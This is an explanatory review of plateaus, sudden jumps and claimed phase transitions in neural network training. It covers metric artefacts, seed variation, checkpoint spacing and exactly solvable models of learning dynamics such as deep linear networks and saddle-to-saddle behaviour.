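# Phase transitions and plateaus in neural network training, and whether what is learned generalises

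## What plateaus, phase transitions and learned structures are

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful. Progress is often uneven, and a network can go through thousands of adjustments with no visible improvement on a task and then master it within a short stretch. A plateau is a stretch of training in which measured performance on a task barely changes. A jump is a rapid rise in measured performance, whatever its cause. Researchers speak of a phase transition when a network's behaviour or internal structure changes qualitatively over a short stretch of training. Learned structure means the internal representations and working parts that training has produced. Researchers want to know whether a jump is real, what causes it, when the structure inside the network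 stops changing, and whether that structure works on problems unlike those in training.

### What happens in a training run

Training begins with random weights and a training set, the collection of examples the network learns from. The loss measures how bad the network's outputs are. A language model, for instance, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

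The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. A gradient step moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so they can later examine what the network was doing at that point. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with other seeds shows which results come from the set-up and which from chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, also describes forked runs, in which several continuations start from one checkpoint and differ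 in a single factor.

Weight decay also matters for changes late in training. It adds a penalty to the loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, so every step also shrinks the weights a little. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that once the network fits its training examples, the gradient of the original loss is close to zero, but the penalty still pushes the weights to shrink. The weights can then drift through a large region of solutions that all fit the training set, towards solutions with smaller weights, which may behave differently on unseen examples. A flat training loss is therefore poor evidence that the network has stopped changing.

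Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token position in its input and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and copies in a weighted average of their information. A multilayer perceptron then transforms each position separately. Heads and perceptrons change the hidden state only by adding to it. As Barez and colleagues note, the hidden state at any layer is therefore the initial one plus everything added so far, which lets researchers estimate what a single head contributes. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit includes induction heads, which find an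 earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

### Training time and model size

Abrupt improvements can appear as model size increases or as training proceeds, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. A curve over model size plots the final scores of separately trained networks, whereas a curve over training time follows a single network. Researchers can therefore compare that network's checkpoints from just before and just after a jump to look for what changed. Plateaus and jumps, as defined above, refer to changes over training time.

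A score can rise steeply with model size without rising steeply during training, and vice versa. For example, every model in a family might learn a task slowly and smoothly, but only the larger ones might get far enough to pass the test before training ends. Scores plotted against size would then jump, even though no model improved suddenly during training. Zhao therefore treats an ability as a score that is defined only once someone specifies the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule.

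### Two meanings of "phase transition"

The term comes from physics, where it has a strict meaning. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a primer for machine-learning readers. A control parameter is a quantity that someone can vary, such as temperature. An order parameter is a number that tells the phases apart, as density tells water from vapour. In a large system, the probability that the order parameter takes the value m has the form

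p(m) ∝ exp(−Λ·s(m)),

where s(m) is a kind of cost and Λ grows with the size of the system. The size does all the work here. Take two candidate values of m whose costs differ by 0.01. With Λ = 100 the cheaper one is about 2.7 times as probable. With Λ = 10,000 it is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, and the other has in effect vanished. If the control parameter now slides until the two costs cross, the small system shifts its weight gradually from one value to the other, while the huge one flips.

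This kind of flip is a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, but with a kink. A standard example is s(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴ with u positive, where s is smallest at m = 0 while r is positive and at m = ±√(−r/u) once r turns negative. Lavie and colleagues note that fluctuations grow near a second-order transition, which could serve as a warning, whereas the order parameter may give no smooth sign before a first-order transition. They also describe crossovers, which are fast but smooth changes rather than true transitions. In a finite experiment, a crossover can look just as sharp as a transition, so a researcher cannot tell the two apart by the steepness of a curve.

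In the strict sense, no neural network undergoes a phase transition, because networks are finite and, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) states, such transitions cannot take place in finite systems. A claim in the strict sense concerns what happens as some quantity grows without bound. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) use a high input dimension as that quantity in their account of grokking (generalisation to held-out examples long after the network has fitted the training ones). The control parameter need not be training time. Lavie and colleagues vary the amount of training data, so their transition separates networks trained on less data from networks trained on more, and does not by itself describe a curve over gradient steps.

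Some neural network research has used "phase transition" in its strict sense. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes early work on associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and whose recall collapses abruptly beyond a certain load. But it also repeats the caution that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the term is then a metaphor for a change of regime.

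Most machine-learning papers use "phase transition" as a metaphor. Barez and colleagues use it for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations, and explicitly do not assume the shifts are discontinuous or simultaneous. Zhao reserves the term for cases where someone specifies a measurable statistic that separates the two regimes and changes more sharply as width, data or compute grows. The statistic should also reflect the mechanism, not just the final accuracy. Few uses of the term meet that standard, so unless an author names a limit, it is safer to read the term as a metaphor.

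### A circuit forms, behaviour changes, the structure settles

Three events are easy to confuse, and a small experiment helps to distinguish them. Suppose a network has learned that Marta's employer is Ito and that Ito's birthplace is Oslo. The two-fact question is "What is the birthplace of Marta's employer?" To answer it in one go, the network has to get from Marta to Ito, the bridge entity, and from Ito to Oslo.

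Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of this kind, with symbols in place of names. The training set contained every individual fact and some of the two-fact questions. The network soon answered the training questions almost perfectly. Its accuracy on unseen questions of the same type started to rise only with further training, and eventually reached 100%.

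To see what had changed inside the network, the researchers took the hidden state that stood for Ito in the middle of the question and replaced it with the one produced by a different fact, such as "Paul's doctor is Ito". If the network still answers Oslo, it represents Ito interchangeably in both contexts. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. It then succeeded more often as accuracy on unseen questions rose.

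So in this run, the circuit (a shared representation of Ito, plus the later layers that use it) formed at the same time as the behaviour changed. But Barez and colleagues stress that internal and behavioural transitions can come at different times and differ in abruptness. A circuit can grow all through a plateau while memorised answers still determine the output, and in that case dating the circuit by the jump in behaviour gives too late a date.

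Settling is a third event, and different parts of what is learned can settle at different times. In Zhang and colleagues' network, the layer at which the bridge entity appears became fixed during the early memorisation stage, but most of the alignment of the representations at that layer came later. Barez and colleagues also cite the reverse order, in which internal features acquire a recognisable meaning while the directions that encode them are still drifting. A circuit analysed right after a jump may therefore still be changing.

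### Three senses of "settled"

What exactly has stopped changing? It can be the outputs, the mechanism or the weights.

A network's outputs have settled when further training no longer changes its answers. Whether they have settled depends on the inputs tested. In the two-fact experiment, the answers to training questions settled before the answers to unseen questions improved.

The mechanism settles when the network keeps computing the answer in the same way. This sense is ambiguous, because the procedure and the components that carry it out can change separately. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits across checkpoints and saw attention heads join and leave, which led them to ask whether the underlying algorithm changed too. Barez and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that the algorithm can persist while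 its components change. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives an example involving three heads in one layer. Head 4 contributes to a task early on, head 5 is prominent at step 3,000, and head 2 still helps at the final checkpoint. By step 32,000, removing head 4 or head 5 improves the result. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of language model training after initial pretraining, measures the two kinds of change separately. One measure tracks how far a mechanism has migrated to new components. The other tracks whether different samples of data still yield the same circuit, which the study takes as a sign that the content has consolidated.

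A network's weights usually keep moving after its performance has converged. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) measured how far they move per step after that point and found the distance nearly constant. The weights can move a long way without changing the network's outputs because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

The only safe inference among weights, mechanism and outputs is that if the weights stop changing completely, the mechanism and outputs are fixed too. Even a small change in the weights can flip an answer that was close to call. Stability in the mechanism or the outputs does not imply stability in the other two. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports behaviour that settles while the neurons that carry it keep changing. Outputs can also keep changing while the mechanism stays the same, for example when a finished circuit grows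 stronger.

### A ladder of tests

Whether learned structure generalises depends on what the test asks of it. The question about Marta's employer can serve at every level.

| Test | What is new to the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | Only the pairing: both facts have served in other two-fact questions, in the same positions | What is the birthplace of Marta's employer? |
| New combinations of known parts | The network has learned both facts singly, but at least one has never served in a two-fact question | The same question |
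| Harder or longer cases | More facts to chain, or distracting text around the question | What is the birthplace of Marta's sister's employer? |
| New facts | People and places absent from training; the prompt or later training supplies the facts | What is the birthplace of Lena's employer? |
| A new rule | A way of combining facts that training never used | Do Marta's employer and Paul's employer share a birthplace? |

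The held-out test draws on the same distribution as the training data. All the others are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, whose problems differ from the training data in a stated way. Stating the difference matters because, as Zhao writes, OOD generalisation is not a single problem, and any guarantee depends on which shift is assumed.

The question is worded identically in the first two rows, but Zhang and colleagues found very different results. Their network learned to answer the held-out questions. When only the first fact (Marta's employer is Ito) was new to two-fact questions, accuracy also improved, but later and only partly. When the second fact (Ito's birthplace is Oslo) was new to that role, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, even though the network had stored the fact and could reproduce it on its own.

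They attribute the failures to how the layers divide the work. For a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers convert it into an output. In a two-fact question, the upper layers must look up a birthplace from the hidden state for Ito, and they have learned to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step in training. In support of this explanation, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the missing facts, fed in as hidden states, and accuracy on the failing tests rose substantially without any extra two-fact questions. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) excluded selected facts from the second step of every training question, and similarly concluded that a network must be trained on a fact in that position before it can use it there in new questions.

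Models trained on ordinary text struggle with easier tasks than these toy results might suggest. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on two-fact questions about birth years, where guessing yields 33.3%. Most scored near that level, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text, a move to the "harder" row of the table, removed most of that advantage. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is loose, however, because researchers can't control which facts in a large text corpus have already served as a second step.

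Tests with new facts show whether a procedure works apart from the content it was learned on, and tests with a new rule show whether the network can use its parts in a way that training never rewarded. The rows run roughly from near to far, but success in a lower row does not guarantee success in the rows above it. For example, if the prompt states both facts about Lena, attention heads can pick up the second one from the text, so the network does not have to retrieve it from its weights, which is the step that failed for Marta.

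## Checks on whether a jump is real

A performance curve depends on the network, but also on how researchers score the answers, which checkpoints they test and whether they average several runs. Each of these choices can create an apparent jump or hide a real one.

### How a scoring rule creates a jump

Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. If the network gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

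| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The exact-match score gains 11 percentage points as per-token accuracy goes from 0.50 to 0.80, and another 49 as it goes from 0.80 to 0.95. So if per-token accuracy climbs steadily during training, the exact-match curve shows a plateau followed by a jump.

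A small test makes the plateau look even flatter. At a per-token accuracy of 0.56, the network gets about 0.3% of whole answers right, so it scores zero on a 100-question test about 74% of the time. A reader of the graph may then conclude that the network cannot do the task.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic mattered in a dispute about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that many of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric. The argument also applies to jumps during training, because it holds whatever makes per-token accuracy rise.

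"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" assumes that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of weights N, for example as (N/c)^α with α negative. Per-token accuracy is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α). The exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is roughly p^L, which can bend sharply upward as N grows if L is large. The number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p), which has no such bend.

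"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps depend on how answers are scored. It used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance (the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer), the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

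Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks with 39 preferred metrics. Hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under only four of these metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. Multiple-choice grade gives a point only if the correct option receives the highest probability. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since more results of any kind will appear under widely used metrics. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply.

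These results show that a metric can create a jump, and that it probably did in several well-known cases. They do not show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that it does. Their assumption of independent errors, which they acknowledge is false, also matters. A network might always get nine of the ten tokens right and miss the tenth because it has not learned to carry a digit. When it learns to carry, its exact-match score goes from 0 to 1 but its per-token accuracy only goes from 0.9 to 1.0, so the smoother curve is the misleading one. An average loss can also hide an abrupt improvement on a few examples, which is why some checkpoint studies break the loss down by example.

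Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted test performance against training loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Models of different sizes followed the same curve.

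For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. The probability the model gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The second score was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to show that emergent abilities no longer appeared suddenly. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Here too it began falling before the threshold.

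Du and colleagues argue that this early fall is not progress on the task. On questions with four options, each equally often correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives every option 0.25 gets 0.75. Neither model uses the question. A score can therefore fall smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 while the model learns only to stop being overconfident, and real progress starts below 0.75. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth Brier curves in the earlier paper reflect the same effect and that only the largest model did better than chance, but this depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalised the scores.

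This is good evidence that a plateau can remain when the metric changes, but weaker evidence for a jump, because performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold, in Du and colleagues' words. Loss also tends to fall more slowly as training goes on, so a bend in a plot against loss may look gentler in a plot against training steps. Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems with a continuous metric, and their loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own data and way of splitting text into tokens.

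Later work has not settled the dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) returns to the point about guessing and argues that a metric's continuity matters less than how its values relate to actual mastery of the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a real jump. The model does become useful quite suddenly to someone who needs a wholly correct sum and therefore cares about exact match, but this is not evidence that anything inside the network changed suddenly.

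### Averaging and checkpoint spacing

Averaging several runs can produce the opposite error, making sudden jumps look like gradual learning. For example, ten runs that differ only in their seed might each jump from an accuracy of 0 to 1, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000, and so on up to step 10,000. Their average accuracy would rise by 0.1 every 1,000 steps. At step 5,500 it would be 0.5, although no run ever had that accuracy.

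Plotting the runs separately avoids this problem. A researcher can also align the curves at their jumps before averaging, but this is risky with noisy data. Even if every curve is pure noise, aligning them at their largest single rise will produce a step in the average.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual rise look sudden. Suppose accuracy in a single run rises steadily from 0 at step 2,000 to 1 at step 9,000. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, starting at step 0, the first four measured values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. A logarithmic time axis can have a similar effect. On a graph running from step 1 to step 1,000,000, this 7,000-step rise takes up only about a ninth of the width.

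Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or nearly 16,000 gradient steps for their model with 1.5 billion weights. That is frequent enough to establish a long plateau, but not to distinguish a change that took 100 steps from one that took 10,000.

### What happens when researchers repeat the run

Many studies of jumps rely on a single seed because large training runs are expensive. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seed matters. They trained five sizes of Pythia, a set of open language models with saved checkpoints, using nine new seeds for each size. The models ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, this gave 50 runs of 143,000 steps each. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so the study cannot separate their effects.

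Across sizes and seeds, the models began to give non-random answers to multiple-choice questions around step 1,000, about when earlier studies saw induction heads form. But the researchers ran these tests only at selected checkpoints, including steps 512, 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000. If one run had started improving at step 600 and another at step 950, the tests would not have distinguished them, so the timing is known to agree across seeds only to within a factor of two or three.

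They agreed less on the answers themselves. Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds using Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always choose the same option and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there. Later in training, each model's answers moved closer to its own final ones. The runs therefore settled on partly different answers, even though accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Agreement may have fallen because early answers rely on crude cues that every run picks up, such as word frequency, while later ones depend more on what a particular run happened to learn.

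To study representations, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property such as a word's part of speech from the hidden states. Probe accuracy rose quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, with similar curves across seeds. The researchers also measured the angle between probes from successive checkpoints, which shrank to about 20 degrees by the end of training. These angles compare checkpoints within a single run, so they do not show whether different seeds encode the information in the same way. The seeds resemble each other in when the information appears and how much of it there is, but even two seeds with identical accuracy curves could store parts of speech in different directions.

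Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers in final accuracy, and both also had sudden spikes in their loss. But both were among the ten runs of the largest size, so anyone training a single model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. The study also provides little evidence about harder abilities, because no model did better than guessing on four of its eight accuracy benchmarks.

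On some tasks, the random seed determines whether a network learns the task at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes to add numbers, using many seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At the smallest size, every run failed. At larger sizes, the results had two peaks, one for runs that failed and one for runs that succeeded, with few in between. Both peaks remained with a continuous metric, so the p¹⁰ effect cannot explain them.

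When outcomes are two-peaked, the average score at a given model size may not describe any single run. If 30% of the runs succeed completely and the rest fail completely, the average is 0.3, but every run scores either 0 or 1. With only one run per size, the curve jumps at the first size where the run happens to succeed, and different seeds could put the jump elsewhere. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that the second peak appeared abruptly as size increased, and that the share of successful runs then grew gradually. However, a peak that grows slowly from nothing can also seem to appear abruptly, because a small sample can miss rare successes. If 5% of runs succeed at a given size, a researcher who trains 20 of them has about a 36% chance of seeing no success.

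If the scores at the end of training have two peaks, the low-scoring runs may be stuck, or they may just need more training. In the example of the ten runs above, the scores at step 5,500 have two peaks because only half the runs have jumped. A researcher who stopped there would count five failures, although all ten runs eventually learn the task.

### A claimed transition in a small language model

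*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports a transition in a transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters of text, and a word counted as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, and the trends in two statistics on the distribution of correct words changed. The loss fell smoothly throughout. The paper rules out a metric artefact because several continuous measures changed together.

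All the measures count a word as incorrect if even one character is wrong, which makes it harder to tell whether a jump is real. If per-character accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of getting a three-letter word right rises about fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.51, while the chance for a one-letter word rises only 1.6-fold. The average length of correct words therefore increases even if the underlying improvement is steady. Averaging the curves over five seeds is not a problem, because it blurs jumps that happen at different steps. A sharp change in the mean therefore suggests that the seeds changed at about the same time.

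The study's main statistic is the index of dispersion, which is the variance in the number of correct words per 21-word window of text, divided by the mean of that number. A Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, has an index of 1, and lower values mean more even spacing. During training, the index for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the index for incorrect words moved in the opposite direction. The study interprets this flip as a reorganisation of how the network produces words.

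The flip follows from the windows' fixed size of 21 words. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words per window has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the index is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even if q rises slowly. The study's other statistic, the divergence of the counts from a Poisson distribution, grows with q for the same reason, so it adds little independent support.

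This calculation does not explain why the index for correct words also returned briefly towards 1 during the transition. The share of correct words may have dipped for a while, or correct words may have come in clusters. The sampling method may also have contributed. The study lists greedy decoding among its settings. This method always chooses the most probable character, so a tiny change in the probabilities can redirect all the text that follows.

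The study trained only one size of model and measured nothing inside it, and it lists internal measurements and other model sizes as future work. It gives reasonable evidence that the network's output changed from fragments to words fairly quickly, but not that the network went through a phase transition.

### The minimum evidence for a phase transition

To support a claim of a phase transition in the loose sense common in machine learning, a study should show at least the following:

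- The change appears in a continuous score for individual tokens or examples. The score beats what a model could get without using the question, and the test is large enough to distinguish a low score from zero.
- Several checkpoints fall within the rise, and on a linear time axis the rise is short compared with the plateau before it.
- Separate curves for several seeds show the rise, and the study reports when it happens in each run and how many runs never show it.
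- Something other than the amount of success changes over the same stretch, such as the kind of error the network makes or the components it relies on. The most convincing result would be that removing a certain component hurts performance after the rise but makes no difference before it.

A claim in the strict sense also has to meet Zhao's condition of growing sharpness, which requires training models at several scales.

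Measurements inside the network need the same checks. For example, the number of attention heads whose induction score exceeds a cutoff can jump even when every head is improving slowly, just as exact-match accuracy can jump when per-token accuracy is improving slowly.

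## Solvable models of plateaus and sudden drops in loss

A jump that passes all these checks still needs an explanation. Some networks are simple enough that researchers can solve the equations of training exactly. In several of these, gradient descent produces long plateaus and sudden drops in loss even though the data stay the same.

### The plateau in a two-layer linear network

A linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix of weights per layer. Adding a second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns, which produces plateaus. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived a formula for these plateaus in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

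The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. With a first weight v and a second weight w, the output is vwx. Suppose the correct output is sx, with s positive, and the average of x² is 1. The average loss is then ½(s − vw)², and gradient descent in small steps gives

τ dv/dt = w(s − vw)

τ dw/dt = v(s − vw)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

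Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so both hardly move when both are close to zero. At v = w = 0 the gradient is zero, so they do not move at all. This is a saddle point because the loss falls if v and w grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

Let a = vw, the strength the network has learned so far. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a). Saxe and colleagues take v = w, a reasonable approximation when both weights start small, so v² + w² = 2a and

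τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

At first a grows exponentially, because s − a is nearly constant, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from a₀, it reaches half of s after

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

For s = 1, the network gets halfway to full strength after about 3.45τ if a₀ = 0.001 and about 6.9τ if a₀ = 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength takes (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2τ, from either starting value. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau but leave the jump just as steep. With a learning rate of 0.001, the network gets halfway after about 3,450 steps from the larger starting value and 6,900 from the smaller, and the rise takes about 2,200 steps.

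The weights change throughout the plateau. If a starts at a₀ = 0.000001, it takes 4.6τ to reach 0.01. This is a ten-thousandfold increase, but the loss falls by only 2% in that time.

A one-layer linear network has no such plateau. Its strength obeys τ da/dt = s − a, so it changes fastest at the start and gets halfway to s after 0.69τ, whatever s is. The delay in the two-layer network comes entirely from multiplying two small weights.

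### Why stronger patterns come first

For a network with many inputs and outputs, Saxe and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has its own strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the patterns, the patterns do not interact and each follows the equation above with its own s.

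The table gives the times for three patterns that all start from a₀ = 0.001.

| Strength s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Share of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ | 93.8% |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.6τ | 11.0τ | 15.4τ | 0.4% |

The network nearly finishes learning each pattern before it makes visible progress on the next, so the loss falls in steps. The steps are distinct only if the patterns' strengths are well separated. For example, patterns of strength 1 and 0.9 would be half learned at 3.45τ and 3.78τ, so their drops in loss would merge into one.

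Saxe and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 32 items, each described by 1,000 features that followed a tree of categories. The formula remained a reasonable approximation when the network started from small random weights, even though these do not line up with the patterns. It also roughly fitted a non-linear network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which deep linear networks reproduced some aspects of how children's concepts develop, including the gradual splitting of broad categories into finer ones.

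In these linear networks, every point with zero gradient is either a saddle or a global minimum. Training therefore can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, and a plateau only delays learning. This is not guaranteed in general for non-linear networks.

### Targets that give little initial signal

Some plateaus are much longer because the training examples initially provide almost no information about which way to go. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses SGD when it has to find an unknown direction in d dimensions and uses each example only once. A random starting direction has an overlap m of about 1/√d with the correct one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000.

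How fast m grows depends on the information exponent k, the lowest positive power of m in the expansion of the loss around m = 0. If the loss is roughly a constant minus mᵏ, its gradient is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. When the inputs are normally distributed and z is the input's component along the correct direction, the target z has k = 1, z² has k = 2 and z³ − 3z has k = 3.

The equation dm/dt = mᵏ⁻¹ keeps only this leading term and ignores the noise in SGD, but it shows the effect of k.

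| Information exponent k | Time from m = 0.01 to m = 1 | Share of that time spent below m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 50% |
| 3 | 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 99% |

This agrees with a proof by Ben Arous and colleagues that, except in the simplest tasks, SGD uses almost all its data on the initial search and then descends rapidly. They also show that the number of examples needed grows as a power of d set by k. Growth in the two-layer linear network follows the k = 2 case, so its plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the starting value shrinks.

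A target with several terms can be easier to learn than one of those terms alone, because learning one term can help the network find the next. For example, if each input is +1 or −1 at random, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ can be easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃. In the longer target, the x₁ term correlates with the output from the start. Once the network has learned x₁, it can detect that x₂ matters in combination with it, and then x₃. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, knowing any one or two of the inputs leaves the output equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the network has no simpler term to learn first.

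Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference by the leap. When the target is written as a sum of products, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product introduces, with the products added in the order that makes this number smallest. The longer target has a leap of 1, which makes it a staircase, and x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. They conjecture that if the target depends on only a few of d inputs, the training time grows roughly as d raised to the leap or to 2, whichever is larger. With 100 inputs, this is on the order of 10,000 steps for the staircase and a million for the product alone, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove a version of the conjecture for certain two-layer networks trained on normally distributed inputs with a modified form of SGD.

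These estimates can change when training repeats examples. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of noisy targets built from products like x₁x₂x₃, cites earlier work in which transformers learned algorithmic tasks faster from a small, repeated data set than from a large one used once. It reports consistent results with a fixed training budget. A long plateau may therefore result from both the task and how training presents the data.

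### From one saddle to the next

A larger network can pass near several saddles in turn, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why the network tends to be simpler at the earlier saddles. If you copy the best solution for a network with one hidden unit into a network with two, and set the extra unit's weights to zero, then in many architectures the gradient is zero for every weight. The wider network is then at a point, usually a saddle, where it computes the same function as the narrower one, even though it could do better.

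The network can also stay simple as it moves between saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and remain identical, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. A wide network close to such a state behaves like a narrow one until some of its units grow or separate from the rest. With each drop in loss, the network then gains one or a few effective units, which may be hidden neurons, attention heads or the filters of an image network.

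In linear networks, all the units grow together towards the strongest pattern, so the timing of the drops depends on the data. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual normalisation of the weights, the head with the largest initial weights outgrows the others. The equation dv/dt = v² illustrates this. If two heads start at 0.02 and 0.01, the smaller has only reached about 0.02 when the larger reaches 1. Under exponential growth, the larger would still be twice the size of the smaller.

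Zhang, Saxe and Latham derived several predictions from this difference and confirmed them in simulations. Extra attention heads shorten the plateaus, because the leading heads start closer together, while extra hidden units make little difference to a linear network. Giving all the patterns the same strength removes every plateau but the first in a linear network and only shortens them in linear self-attention. Larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus in both and make the steps less distinct. (A related explanation of grokking involves a late switch from a regime in which internal features hardly change to one in which they do.)

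The number of drops can also depend on how a layer's weights are arranged, so counting drops does not reveal how many parts a task has. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) restates a result about the weights that determine what a linear attention layer attends to. The loss falls in a single sharp drop if these weights form one merged matrix, but if they form two separate matrices, the layer moves from saddle to saddle and learns the main directions of variation in the data one at a time.

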